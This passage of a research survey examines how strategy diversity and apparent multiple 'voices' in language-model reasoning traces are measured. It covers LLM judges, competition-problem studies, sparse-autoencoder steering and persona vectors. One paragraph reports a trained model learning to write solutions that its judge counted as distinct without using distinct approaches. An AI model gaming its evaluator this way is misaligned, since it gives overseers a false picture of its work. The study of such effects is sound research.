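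This is good evidence that the judges mostly agree about which responses belong together, but they could still report different numbers of strategies. If another judge merges the two small groups in the split of 24, 6 and 2, the index is 0.95, although the count falls from three to two. If the other judge instead moves three responses from the group of 24 into a new group, the index is 0.75 and the count rises to four. Moving four gives 0.69. An index of 0.72 is therefore compatible with quite different counts. D is less sensitive than the count to some of these disagreements. For example, merging the two small groups lowers it only from 0.40 to 0.38. Both judges worked from the same descriptions of the responses, so the index doesn't reflect any mistakes in those descriptions.

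Lee and colleagues repeated their counts with a second judge and got the following expected numbers of approaches in 16 correct responses from Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version of the model | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Extra reward for varied text | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Extra reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

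Both judges found fewer approaches after every kind of training, so this result doesn't depend on the judge. But among the trained versions, GPT-5.2 found the most approaches in the version with varied equations, while Claude found the fewest in it. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between versions are too small to rank them, especially since repeating the training with other random seeds changed the counts by about 0.1.

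A judge becomes even less reliable if a model has trained on its verdicts. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for producing solutions that a Qwen judge placed in small groups. During training, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge, but by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge classified as different without using different approaches. So anyone who counts strategies needs a judge that had no role in training the model.

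### What models list when asked for several methods

*Beyond Accuracy* took 80 problems from US competitions and sorted the solutions people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. It gave each of four models every problem twice, asking once for a single solution and once for several distinct strategies. Two language models matched the resulting solutions to the human strategies, and people settled their disagreements.

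| Model | Problems solved, one solution requested | Problems solved, several requested | Distinct valid strategies | Human strategies found (of 217) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 80 | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 77 | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 78 | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 69 | 110 | 100 |

Accuracy on the single-solution prompt barely reflects these differences. Claude solved only four fewer problems than Gemini but listed 74 fewer strategies.

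However, the study doesn't show that people have a wider range of strategies than models. It compares one response from one model with solutions that a whole community posted. Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies (80.6%), plus 50 valid strategies outside the human set. The solutions are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

One response per prompt is a small sample, so the researchers ran the prompt twice more on 20 of the problems. The total number of strategies rose from 144 to 167 and then 177. These totals must count a strategy once for each model that listed it, because the 20 problems have only 55 human strategies. DeepSeek had found 28 of the 55 after the first round, 36 after the second and 38 after the third. Its first responses therefore missed about a quarter of the strategies it found over three rounds, so the difference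 between DeepSeek's 152 strategies and GPT-5.4's 151 is meaningless.

The coverage formula predicts these shrinking gains, since common strategies turn up early and rare ones take longer to appear. The shrinking gains therefore don't show that a model is near the end of its range. Gemini had the highest total after three rounds, 39 of the 55, and the data don't show where that total would have leveled off.

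### Strategies a model can use and those it does use

*Beyond Accuracy* counts the strategies models can produce when asked for several, while Yeo and colleagues count the strategies a model uses without such a request. These counts can differ. For example, a model might list the difference of squares whenever someone asks for several ways to factor 391, but always use trial division when asked only whether 391 is prime.

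A model can have many more usable strategies than its repeated samples show. To find problems that allow several approaches, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four for each of 7,500 problems, then prompted Qwen3-4B to follow each one. They kept an approach if at least one of eight attempts reached the right answer, which left at least three distinct approaches for 2,469 problems. On 150 of these problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B used an average of only 2.3 approaches per problem in 16 correct responses when the prompt didn't specify one. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that samples from an ordinary prompt leave out methods a model could use if told to.

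Hu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a larger reward for correct solutions that used a rare strategy, then compared its responses with human methods on 20 competition problems. On one geometry problem, 32 samples from the original model used two of five known methods, while 32 from the trained model used all five. On a counting problem, the number rose from one of four to three. The two models did equally well on 16 of the 20 problems. Training may have brought out methods the original model could already use, or taught it new ones. Or the trained model may have solved the hard problems more often, and so had more correct solutions to count. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar reward, the number of approaches fell, so the method doesn't always work.

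A model may also be able to name a strategy that it can't carry out. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve each problem with three different approaches, and another copy to write up one approach in three formats. On problems where the model could carry out the alternatives, the first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could, the gain was 3.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. To find out whether a model can use a strategy, researchers therefore need to tell it to use that strategy and check the result.

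Even with the same prompt, how often a model uses each strategy depends on the *temperature*, a number by which the software divides every token's score before it calculates the probabilities. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose that one token decides between two strategies, and that at a temperature of 1 the model uses the rarer one 5% of the time, so the odds against it are 19 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds become 19^(1/0.7), or about 67 to 1, and the rarer strategy's share falls to 1.5%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once then requires about 200 samples instead of 59. In real responses, the choice is usually spread over many tokens, so the effect is harder to calculate.

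Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to count approaches and at 0.7 to measure accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* mostly kept each provider's default settings, which may explain some of the differences between the models it tested. A statement such as "this model uses trial division 70% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt and the settings.

### Asking a model for its own mix

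In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to distrust two alternatives that would take much less compute than repeated sampling: asking the model how often it uses each method, and having it pick a method at random in its usual proportions. They told models to draw one value from a stated distribution, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, in each of 1,024 separate runs. The models strongly favoured certain values, such as 7. If Gemini 3.0 Pro had drawn its digits uniformly, the probability of a result as uneven as its own would have been below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

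In another test, the model had to choose one of four servers to inspect for intruders. The prompt stated that each server should have an equal chance of being inspected, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70.0% of runs and server B in 29.7%. An attacker who knew these rates could attack server D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had chosen uniformly.

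The software draws each token at random using the network's probabilities, and asking for equal chances doesn't make those probabilities equal. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings didn't fix this, and neither did turning off written reasoning. The order of the options also mattered. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, it favoured "left" and "right".

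Post-training seems to make this worse. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, while the version trained to reason gave 69.4% to the digit 3.

Suppose a model uses trial division on 70% of its runs, and someone asks it to pick between trial division and the difference of squares in its usual proportions. Even if the model could report the 70% correctly, its picks probably wouldn't match that figure, and they might depend on which method the prompt names first. Asking it to state the percentages avoids the random draw, but the server test shows that a model can have the right distribution in its prompt and act on a very different one. The evidence against stated percentages is indirect, because Gu and colleagues didn't ask models about their own strategies.

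Asking for many picks in a single response also has problems. This sometimes gave roughly the right proportions of digits, but in some cases the sequence repeated every ten values. A model shown all its earlier picks in the prompt tended to avoid the most recent ones. *Beyond Accuracy* also deliberately discourages repetition by asking for several strategies, so its lists can show which strategies a model knows but not how often it uses them.

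Models are much better at random selection when the prompt supplies a random number. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.5, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, correctly chose the fifth colour. In tests with the digits 0 to 9, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters produced results consistent with uniform draws. An experimenter could use this technique to impose a 70–30 mix of methods on a model, but would still need samples to estimate the model's own mix.

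## Can separate voices be found within one reasoning trace?

Yeo and colleagues left abandoned attempts, doubts and checks out of their count of strategies. Kim and colleagues, who argue that reasoning models simulate a group discussion, studied traces that included this material. Their paper first appeared in January 2026, and they later presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, with the same abstract.

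They collected responses from six models to 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The other four (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B and two Llama models) were *instruction-tuned*, meaning they had been trained to follow instructions but not to produce long traces. They prompted every model to write out its reasoning before answering, so all six produced some kind of trace. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, as do QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B, so these two pairs give the fairest comparisons.

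### How the judge divides a trace

An LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, first counted four conversational behaviours in each trace: questions that are later answered, perspective shifts (any move to a different idea, assumption or approach), conflicts of perspective (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciliations, where the text combines conflicting views. If a trace on the 391 question tries 7 and continues with "wait, 391 is 400 minus 9", the judge would probably count a perspective shift and perhaps a conflict.

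The judge then divided the trace into perspectives and described the personality and expertise of each. Its instructions defined a perspective as a distinct viewpoint or "reasoning role". The signs they listed included words such as "wait", "but" and "actually", corrections, and shifts from calculating to checking or from one part of the problem to another. By these criteria, the notes of a single person working carefully through a problem could easily contain several perspectives.

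For personality, the judge filled in a ten-item questionnaire as if it were the perspective in question. Two items measure each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The scores run from 1 to 5. If *N* perspectives have scores *v*₁ to *v*_N on a trait, with mean *m*, the diversity of the trace on that trait is the standard deviation

P = √( Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *m*)² / *N* )

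The five perspectives in the chemistry trace had agreeableness scores of 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, and the 1 was the sceptical checker's. The mean is 3, so the diversity is P = √(6/5) ≈ 1.1. A trace with one perspective always has a diversity of zero.

The judge wrote a short description of each perspective's expertise, such as that of a physicist who specialises in abstract models. The researchers then measured how widely these descriptions varied in meaning.

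### How reasoning models differed

The judge found about 2.9 perspectives per trace in the reasoning models and about 1.4 in the others. Conversational behaviours were also much more common in the reasoning models and appeared more often on harder problems.

Reasoning models write longer traces, and a longer text has more room for a "wait". To allow for this, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation for the chance that a trace shows a behaviour:

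chance = β(model) + γ · log(number of words) + μ(problem)

The term μ accounts for everything about a problem that makes the behaviour more or less likely, so β measures the difference between models on the same problem and at the same length. The differences remained large, which is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain them. However, the adjustment depends on the assumed logarithmic curve wherever the two types of model rarely write traces of the same length.

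Personality diversity also differed when adjusted for the number of perspectives. The table shows the differences in points, and the maximum possible diversity is 2.

| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.57 | +0.83 |
| Agreeableness | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Openness | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Extraversion | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.40 |

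The perspectives in reasoning models' traces differed more in how anxious and agreeable they seemed, but less in how diligent they seemed. The judge's descriptions of the perspectives' expertise also varied more.

### The test on human debates

These results depend on the judge, so Kim and colleagues tested it on text where the right answer was known. They took 1,196 conversations from the public debate series Intelligence Squared, each with two to eight speakers, removed the speakers' names and ran each transcript together into a single block. The judge's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers and 0.89 with the true number of turns.

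They also checked whether the judge assigned each token to the right speaker. Its labels were "perspective 1", "perspective 2" and so on, so the researchers matched them to the real speakers in whichever way gave the highest score. The judge was right on 82% of tokens with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. These scores are well above chance, but with two speakers chance is at least 50%, because the better of the two ways to match two labels always gets at least half the tokens right.

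Kim and colleagues weight these scores by the number of perspectives the judge found in the model traces, and estimate an overall accuracy of 73% for those traces. This assumes that the traces have speakers, and that these speakers are as easy to tell apart as people in a debate. Both assumptions are doubtful. Debaters often address each other, mention their own work and talk for several paragraphs at a time. In one of the traces printed in the paper, many of the judge's "utterances" are a single sentence.

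The judge could also be systematically overcounting speakers despite the correlation of 0.86, because a rank correlation only measures whether texts with more speakers get higher estimates. A judge that always counted one speaker too many would have a perfect correlation of 1, yet it would report two voices in every monologue. The token scores would reveal this error in debates, because tokens assigned to the extra speaker would count as wrong. But every conversation in the test had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't measure how often the judge finds several voices in a text that has only one.

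### What a single author would add

The strength of the judge's verdict as evidence depends on that missing error rate. Suppose the judge reports several voices in 90% of texts that have several speakers. If it also does so in 5% of texts by one author, the report is 18 times as likely for a text with several speakers, which makes it strong evidence. If it does so in 60% of texts by one author, the report is only 1.5 times as likely and is weak evidence. The debates give us a rough idea of how often the judge reports several voices when there are several speakers, but not of how often it does so when there is one author.

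The other figure matters because in one sense every trace has a single author. One network with fixed weights computes the probabilities for every token. Success at separating real speakers shows that the judge can detect differences in style and opinion, but one author can produce such differences too. A philosopher may spend a page on an objection before answering it, and someone choosing between two jobs may argue in a diary for each in turn.

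A good control would therefore be text in which one person argues with themselves, such as philosophical essays with objections and replies, or transcripts of people thinking aloud while they solve a problem. The researchers could also give the judge one debater's speech from the debate transcripts, since debaters often set out their opponents' arguments in order to rebut them. If the judge found one voice in nearly all of these texts, then finding three in a trace would mean that the trace differs from ordinary self-argument. If it found three in these texts too, the counts would still be useful, but mostly as a measure of how much self-questioning a text contains. The word "society" would then apply as well to a person's notes as to DeepSeek-R1's traces.

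Researchers could also remove "wait" and "but" from some traces and add them to others without changing the mathematics. If the judge's count of perspectives changed, the judge would be responding largely to the words on its list.

The judge does not always find a second voice when a model's reasoning changes direction. In DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge counted two perspective shifts and a conflict but only one perspective. It counted seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same sentence.

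However, two details in the examples printed by Kim and colleagues suggest that the divisions can be arbitrary. In the chemistry trace, one sentence opens with "But" and only restates the reaction conditions, yet the judge assigned it to the sceptical checker. In DeepSeek-R1's rewriting trace, a passage of about a dozen sentences appears twice. The judge split it among at least five perspectives the first time and assigned all of it to one of them the second time. Either the model repeated itself or the judge copied the passage by mistake, but in both cases the judge assigned the same sentences to different speakers.

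These problems don't arise in the same way when a text really has several sources. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) studies traces written by several AI agents, where each passage has a true author. In one of its methods, a language model divides the trace among the agents. The prompt gives the exact number of speakers, requires each of them to have some of the text, and forbids assigning everything to one speaker. These instructions are accurate for a trace written by three agents, but on a single model's trace the same prompt would produce three speakers whatever the text contained. The judge that Kim and colleagues used was at least able to answer that there was only one.

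### Expertise and personality

The debate speakers have published biographies, so the judge's inferences about expertise could also be checked. The diversity of expertise that the judge inferred had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the diversity of the biographies. This moderately supports the claim that the judge can tell a varied panel from a uniform one, but it isn't evidence that any particular description is accurate. The same check can't be done on a reasoning trace, because no part of a trace has a biography to compare with.

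The personality scores have the weakest support. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with the debaters' personalities, so nobody knows how well the judge can infer a person's traits from this sort of text. The questionnaire is also a poor fit for pieces of a solution. One item is "tends to find fault with others", so a passage devoted to finding mistakes will score as disagreeable, as the sceptical checker did. Other items are about getting nervous and handling stress, so a hesitant passage will score as neurotic. In the chemistry trace, the perspective with the maximum neuroticism score of 5 was the one that struggled to work out the shape of a molecule.

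The largest differences in the table may therefore reflect only that reasoning models check and doubt their work more, which is then scored as personality. The result for conscientiousness fits this too. Two of the items are about whether someone is lazy or thorough, and few parts of a worked solution read as lazy.

Kim and colleagues write that their "goal is not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of a discussion. They also note that some theories of human thought make this distinction unclear, because people may learn to reason by internalising conversations with others. In the abstract, they make a stronger claim, attributing the models' better reasoning to the simulation of "multi-agent-like interactions". They base this claim partly on experiments in which they altered a model's activations and trained small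 models on dialogues.

The judge's readings alone support the narrower conclusion that reasoning models produce text more like a conversation, with more questions, corrections and changes of direction. The difference is too large and consistent to be an accident of labelling. The number of voices in a given trace is much less certain, and these measurements don't show that the voices belong to separate entities with their own personalities.

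### Whether people agree about a trace

If the number of voices depends on how a text reads, human readers are the natural standard. Kim and colleagues compared the judge's counts of the four behaviours with human ratings, using the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 if two raters differ only by a constant amount and near 0 if their ratings are unrelated. It was 0.86 for conflicts of perspective, 0.74 for perspective shifts, 0.66 for reconciliations and 0.63 for questions and answers. This is fairly good agreement about individual moves in a trace, although the measure ignores whether the judge consistently counts more than the human raters. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison for the number of perspectives. Herrmann and colleagues had a judge tag the paragraphs of traces with their eight roles, and they say this step still needs to be validated against human annotators.

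Human readers may not agree with each other either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) studied inferences on which standard logic and everyday judgement can differ. For example, standard logic allows the step from "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home", but most people would reject that conclusion. Two annotators read 34 traces from a Qwen3 reasoning model and 34 from a related model without reasoning training, and labelled the reasoning style of each as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined.

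The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other model. If they would agree on 40% of traces by chance, these values mean they agreed on about 57% and 49%. Both values are imprecise because there were only 34 traces per model, but the true agreement is unlikely to be high.

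Most of the disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed", so the annotators disagreed mainly about whether a trace had one style or two. This is close to asking how many perspectives it has. In answering the recycling question, the model without reasoning training noted that "P or Q" follows from "P" in logic, then rejected the conclusion because nothing in the premise makes incineration acceptable. One annotator called this everyday reasoning, and the other called it mixed. A judge looking for voices could similarly report a logician and a person with common sense, or one person who knows some logic but doesn't think it is enough to answer the question.

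Ozeki and colleagues also had the annotators mark whether each trace contained explicit logical language, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. They then used a fixed rule to assign each trace a style based on these marks. For example, a trace with only logical cues was labelled formal, and one with both logical and everyday cues was labelled a conflict. Agreement on the computed labels rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only to 0.19 for the other model.

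So for the reasoning model, much of the disagreement came from how the annotators combined the cues, not whether they saw them. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose human raters and judge agreed fairly well about individual behaviours. (Kappa and the intraclass correlation are different scales, so the numbers aren't comparable.) Counting specific moves in a trace, such as corrections or checks, would give researchers more reliable measurements than asking how many speakers there are. The low figure for the other model suggests that even this may fail when the text is less explicit. It also complicates comparisons between the two types of model, since a judge may find fewer voices in the instruction-tuned models partly because their text has fewer explicit cues.

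### How often a trace changes approach

A new voice can appear in a trace without a new strategy. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for *reasoning shifts*, points where a model abandons its strategy mid-trace and adopts a clearly different one. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning, saving copies at intervals. The models produced more than a million traces while working on cryptic crossword clues, competition mathematics problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which a player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them.

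GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift. A trace could qualify only if it first passed a filter for cues such as "wait" or "actually". On mathematics problems, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority vote of human annotators with a kappa of 0.79. This agreement was far higher than for reasoning style, perhaps because a change of method is more definite than a style.

Only 6.31% of traces contained a shift, even though the prompts invited the models to reconsider. The rate was also low for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in which Kim and colleagues found many perspective shifts. At each sampling temperature, at most 0.25% of its traces on the mathematics problems had a shift, although a summary table in the same paper gives 4.96%. Both studies can be right because they count different things. Kim and colleagues count any move to another idea or assumption as a perspective shift,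 and one trace can have dozens. A model that repeats its division of 391 by 7 to check it has changed its perspective in their sense but not its strategy. Most of the "waits" in a trace are probably perspective shifts of this kind.

The true rate of strategy changes may be higher than 6.31% because, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge, the filter misses any change a model makes without a cue word. The models they trained were also much smaller than current reasoning models.

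Their most striking figure is about accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift reached the right answer 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. But this comparison is misleading, because it pools three very different tasks. About 83% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed approach or not. The separate results are more informative:

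| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, shifted traces were clearly less accurate. On crosswords, they were more accurate in one analysis but less accurate in another analysis in the paper, which appears to use the same traces, so the crossword result is unsettled.

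Part of the gap in mathematics arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model may be more likely to change approach in runs that are already going badly. This is compatible with the paper's own interpretation that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning. There is stronger evidence against the popular picture of a sudden insight that rescues a failing solution, because shifted traces should do better than they do if such rescues were common.

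Kim and colleagues took a more favourable view of conversation in traces. They estimated that reasoning models' accuracy was 26 percentage points higher than that of instruction-tuned models, and that 7 of those points came directly through conversational and social behaviours. But the models they compared differ in many ways, and training could have made the reasoning models both better at reasoning and more conversational without the conversation contributing anything. Kim and colleagues also define the 26-point total as the sum of four components, but the components they report (6, 7, 0 and 1 points) add up to only 14.

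Reconsidering can help when someone else prompts it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question twice, the second time with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The improvement was larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added sentence from the effect of a second attempt. But a "wait" can precede an improvement even in a model whose own changes of approach in mathematics usually accompany failure, so the word alone is a poor guide to what the reasoning around it achieves.

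## Do the voices in the text match activity inside the model?

An LLM judge identifies voices in a reasoning trace from the text alone. If the voices also correspond to something inside the model that wrote the trace, that model's activations should change when the voice changes, and altering the activations should alter the voices. In 2026, Kim and colleagues altered a model's activations to make its reasoning more conversational and found a large effect on accuracy. The same year, Herrmann and colleagues tracked eight roles through the activations of four models and found only a weak match between text and activations.

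### Raising a "surprise" feature

At each token, a model's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number on the list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The directions *d* are fixed, and for any one token nearly all the weights *f* are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages where its weight is largest.

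Kim and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model *distilled* from (trained on the output of) the larger DeepSeek-R1. An LLM judge estimated how often each feature was active in conversations as opposed to other text. The researchers chose a feature that was active mostly in conversations and usually near the start of a sentence. This feature, number 30939, responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational, and it was active on about one token in 6,000.

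To steer the model, they added a multiple of this feature's direction to the activations at every token the model generated:

*a*′ = *a* + *s* · *d*

The model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8% with *s* = 10 and fell to 23.8% with *s* = −10.

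The steered traces also read more like conversations. After adjusting for length, Kim and colleagues found that traces with *s* = 10 averaged 2.2 more questions with answers, 1.2 more perspective shifts and 1.1 more conflicts than unsteered traces. Checks of a result against the target rose by 5.8 per trace, but this comparison did not adjust for length.

In one printed example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph, used numbers it had not been given, such as 2.5 and 1.5, and gave a wrong equation. With steering, it opened with "Okay, so I have this problem" and tried and rejected one combination after another until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75.

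### More dialogue or more attempts?

The added direction caused the gain in accuracy, since nothing else differed between the two conditions, but it is less clear how. Kim and colleagues think conversation helps the model explore possible solutions. But the feature may instead lead the model to check its results and keep going, with the conversational tone as a by-product.

Persistence particularly helps in Countdown, because anyone can check a candidate solution by doing the arithmetic. Suppose a model finds a solution on 10% of its attempts and always recognises it. It would solve 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of problems with three attempts per problem and 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with eight. Five extra attempts could therefore produce a gain of about the observed size, whether the trace reads like a debate or one person's rough notes.

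Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out how the steering worked. The estimated effect on accuracy was 0.066 through four behaviours (checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target) and 0.228 through a "direct" path, so the four behaviours account for about 22% of the total. "Direct" means only that the effect did not pass through those four behaviours. The model did not include the conversational behaviours as intermediate steps, so it can't show how much of the gain came through dialogue.

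In a more informative control experiment, the researchers steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 problems. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.17 percentage points more than the others. This is evidence that the type of feature matters and that not just any disturbance of the activations would produce the same gain. But the surprise feature raised accuracy by 27.7 points, so most of its gain is not common to conversational features.

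Another difference between the two control groups is that only the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences. A feature active there may influence how a sentence opens, and so what the model does next, whether or not it is related to conversation. A better comparison group would be features for openings such as "Therefore" or "First", which are common in text with a single speaker.

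### Features that respond to words

Kim and colleagues also looked for signs of more varied personalities and expertise in the activations, using an LLM judge to sort the dictionary's features by their descriptions. Steering with the surprise feature increased the number of different personality-related features active in a trace by 316 and the number of expertise-related ones by 391, after adjusting for length. One personality feature that became more active was for informal expressions of confusion or frustration.

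This is weak evidence of separate voices. The judge classed 15,436 of the 32,768 features (47%) as related to expertise, so the category is very broad. A trace full of "hmm" and "wait" would also activate a feature for expressions of confusion even if it had only one voice. The researchers also read the features from the layer they had steered. If the added direction was still present in those activations, it could have activated related features by itself.

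In a further test, an ordinary Llama model processed traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and three other models. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of personality and expertise features in the Llama model. Because the Llama model had not written the traces, this result confirms a difference in the text but is not evidence about the activity inside DeepSeek-R1 when it wrote them.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why sparse autoencoders may favour features for individual words. Training penalises large weights, which in a simple case means subtracting a fixed amount from each weight and setting it to zero if nothing is left. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 along one direction, while the reasoning around it contributes 0.1 along each of 100 directions. Both contributions have the same overall size, because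 √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the penalty subtracts 0.15, the weight for "wait" falls to 0.85 and all 100 weights for the reasoning become zero, so the autoencoder represents only the word.

To see whether this happens in practice, they looked for features that were much more active in worked solutions than in ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the ordinary text. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. Another language model then tried to find counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. For each one, it wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer did, so none of the 248 qualified as a feature for reasoning itself. Some responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

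Ma and colleagues tested only single features that they had selected in this way, and note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. Their results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who describe feature 30939 as a marker of surprise and not as a feature for reasoning. But they show why successful steering is weak evidence about what a feature represents. Raising a feature that only detects "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often, which changes the text that follows.

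One way around this problem is to look at the activations before the word appears. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) searches the same distilled model for features that strongly affect whether it writes "wait" next, then uses them to steer the model. A feature found this way can't just be a response to a "wait" already in the text, although it may still reflect a habit of phrasing rather than a second viewpoint.

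### Training on dialogues and monologues

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the training instead of the activations. They trained small models on 500 worked Countdown solutions, written either as dialogues or as monologues. In the dialogues, two to four characters with stated personalities and expertise, such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, took turns speaking. The monologues covered the same problems in one voice. Kim and colleagues then trained the models on Countdown with reinforcement learning, giving a reward for correct answers and a small one for the right format.

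| Model and training step | Started on dialogues | Started on monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Qwen's dialogue version had an early lead over its monologue version that later disappeared, while Llama's gap grew. According to a caption in the paper, the two versions eventually converge. That is hard to reconcile with Llama's 40% for dialogue and 18% for monologue, unless the monologue version caught up after step 150.

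The problems and their answers were the same in both sets, so the difference must come from how the solutions were written. But the sets may differ in more than the number of speakers. In the printed dialogue, one character gets 20 and points out that the target is 32, and the other starts to recalculate. The printed monologue goes straight to the right answer and then checks it. If these examples are typical, the dialogues taught the models to notice a failure and try something else, which a single voice can do too. Training on monologues with the same failed attempts, or on dialogues in which the characters only take turns stating correct steps, would show whether the difference comes from the number of speakers or from the failed attempts and corrections.

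Dialogue also appeared in a copy of Qwen-2.5-3B that had not trained on either set of solutions. Over 250 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its traces came to contain more questions and conflicts, neither of which was rewarded. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined. These results could mean that conversational text helps a model search for answers, but they could also mean that the model learned to test more candidates and wrote "no, that's 37" whenever one failed.

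These experiments are good evidence that the form of written reasoning affects how quickly a small model learns. None of them measured activations, so they don't show whether a model that writes as two characters has two corresponding activation patterns.

### Eight roles in the activations

Herrmann and colleagues addressed that question more directly. They took their eight roles from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 account of how people solve problems. The interpreter restates the problem, the analyst looks for its structure, the planner outlines an approach and the solver carries it out. The explorer tries other ideas, the verifier checks results, the monitor tracks progress and notices confusion, and the arbiter commits to an answer.

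Each role's direction, or *persona vector*, is the model's average activations under an instruction such as "Respond like a strategic planner" minus its average under an opposite one such as "Do not plan or outline". Suppose that activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) and (1, 1). The persona vector would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A token with activations (2, 1) would then have a score of

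(3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2

The researchers calculated eight such scores at every token of a trace. On average, the interpreter score was highest at the beginning and the arbiter score at the end, with the explorer and solver scores prominent in between. This is a sensible order for solving a problem, and it resembles the order in the text.

For models that write a trace, the averages came only from the text after the trace. The planner vector therefore represents how the model's final answers differ when it is told to plan. The researchers then looked for the same direction in its reasoning, which assumes that planning looks the same in both places. That may be reasonable, but if planning looks different inside a trace, the match could be poor even when the model is planning there.

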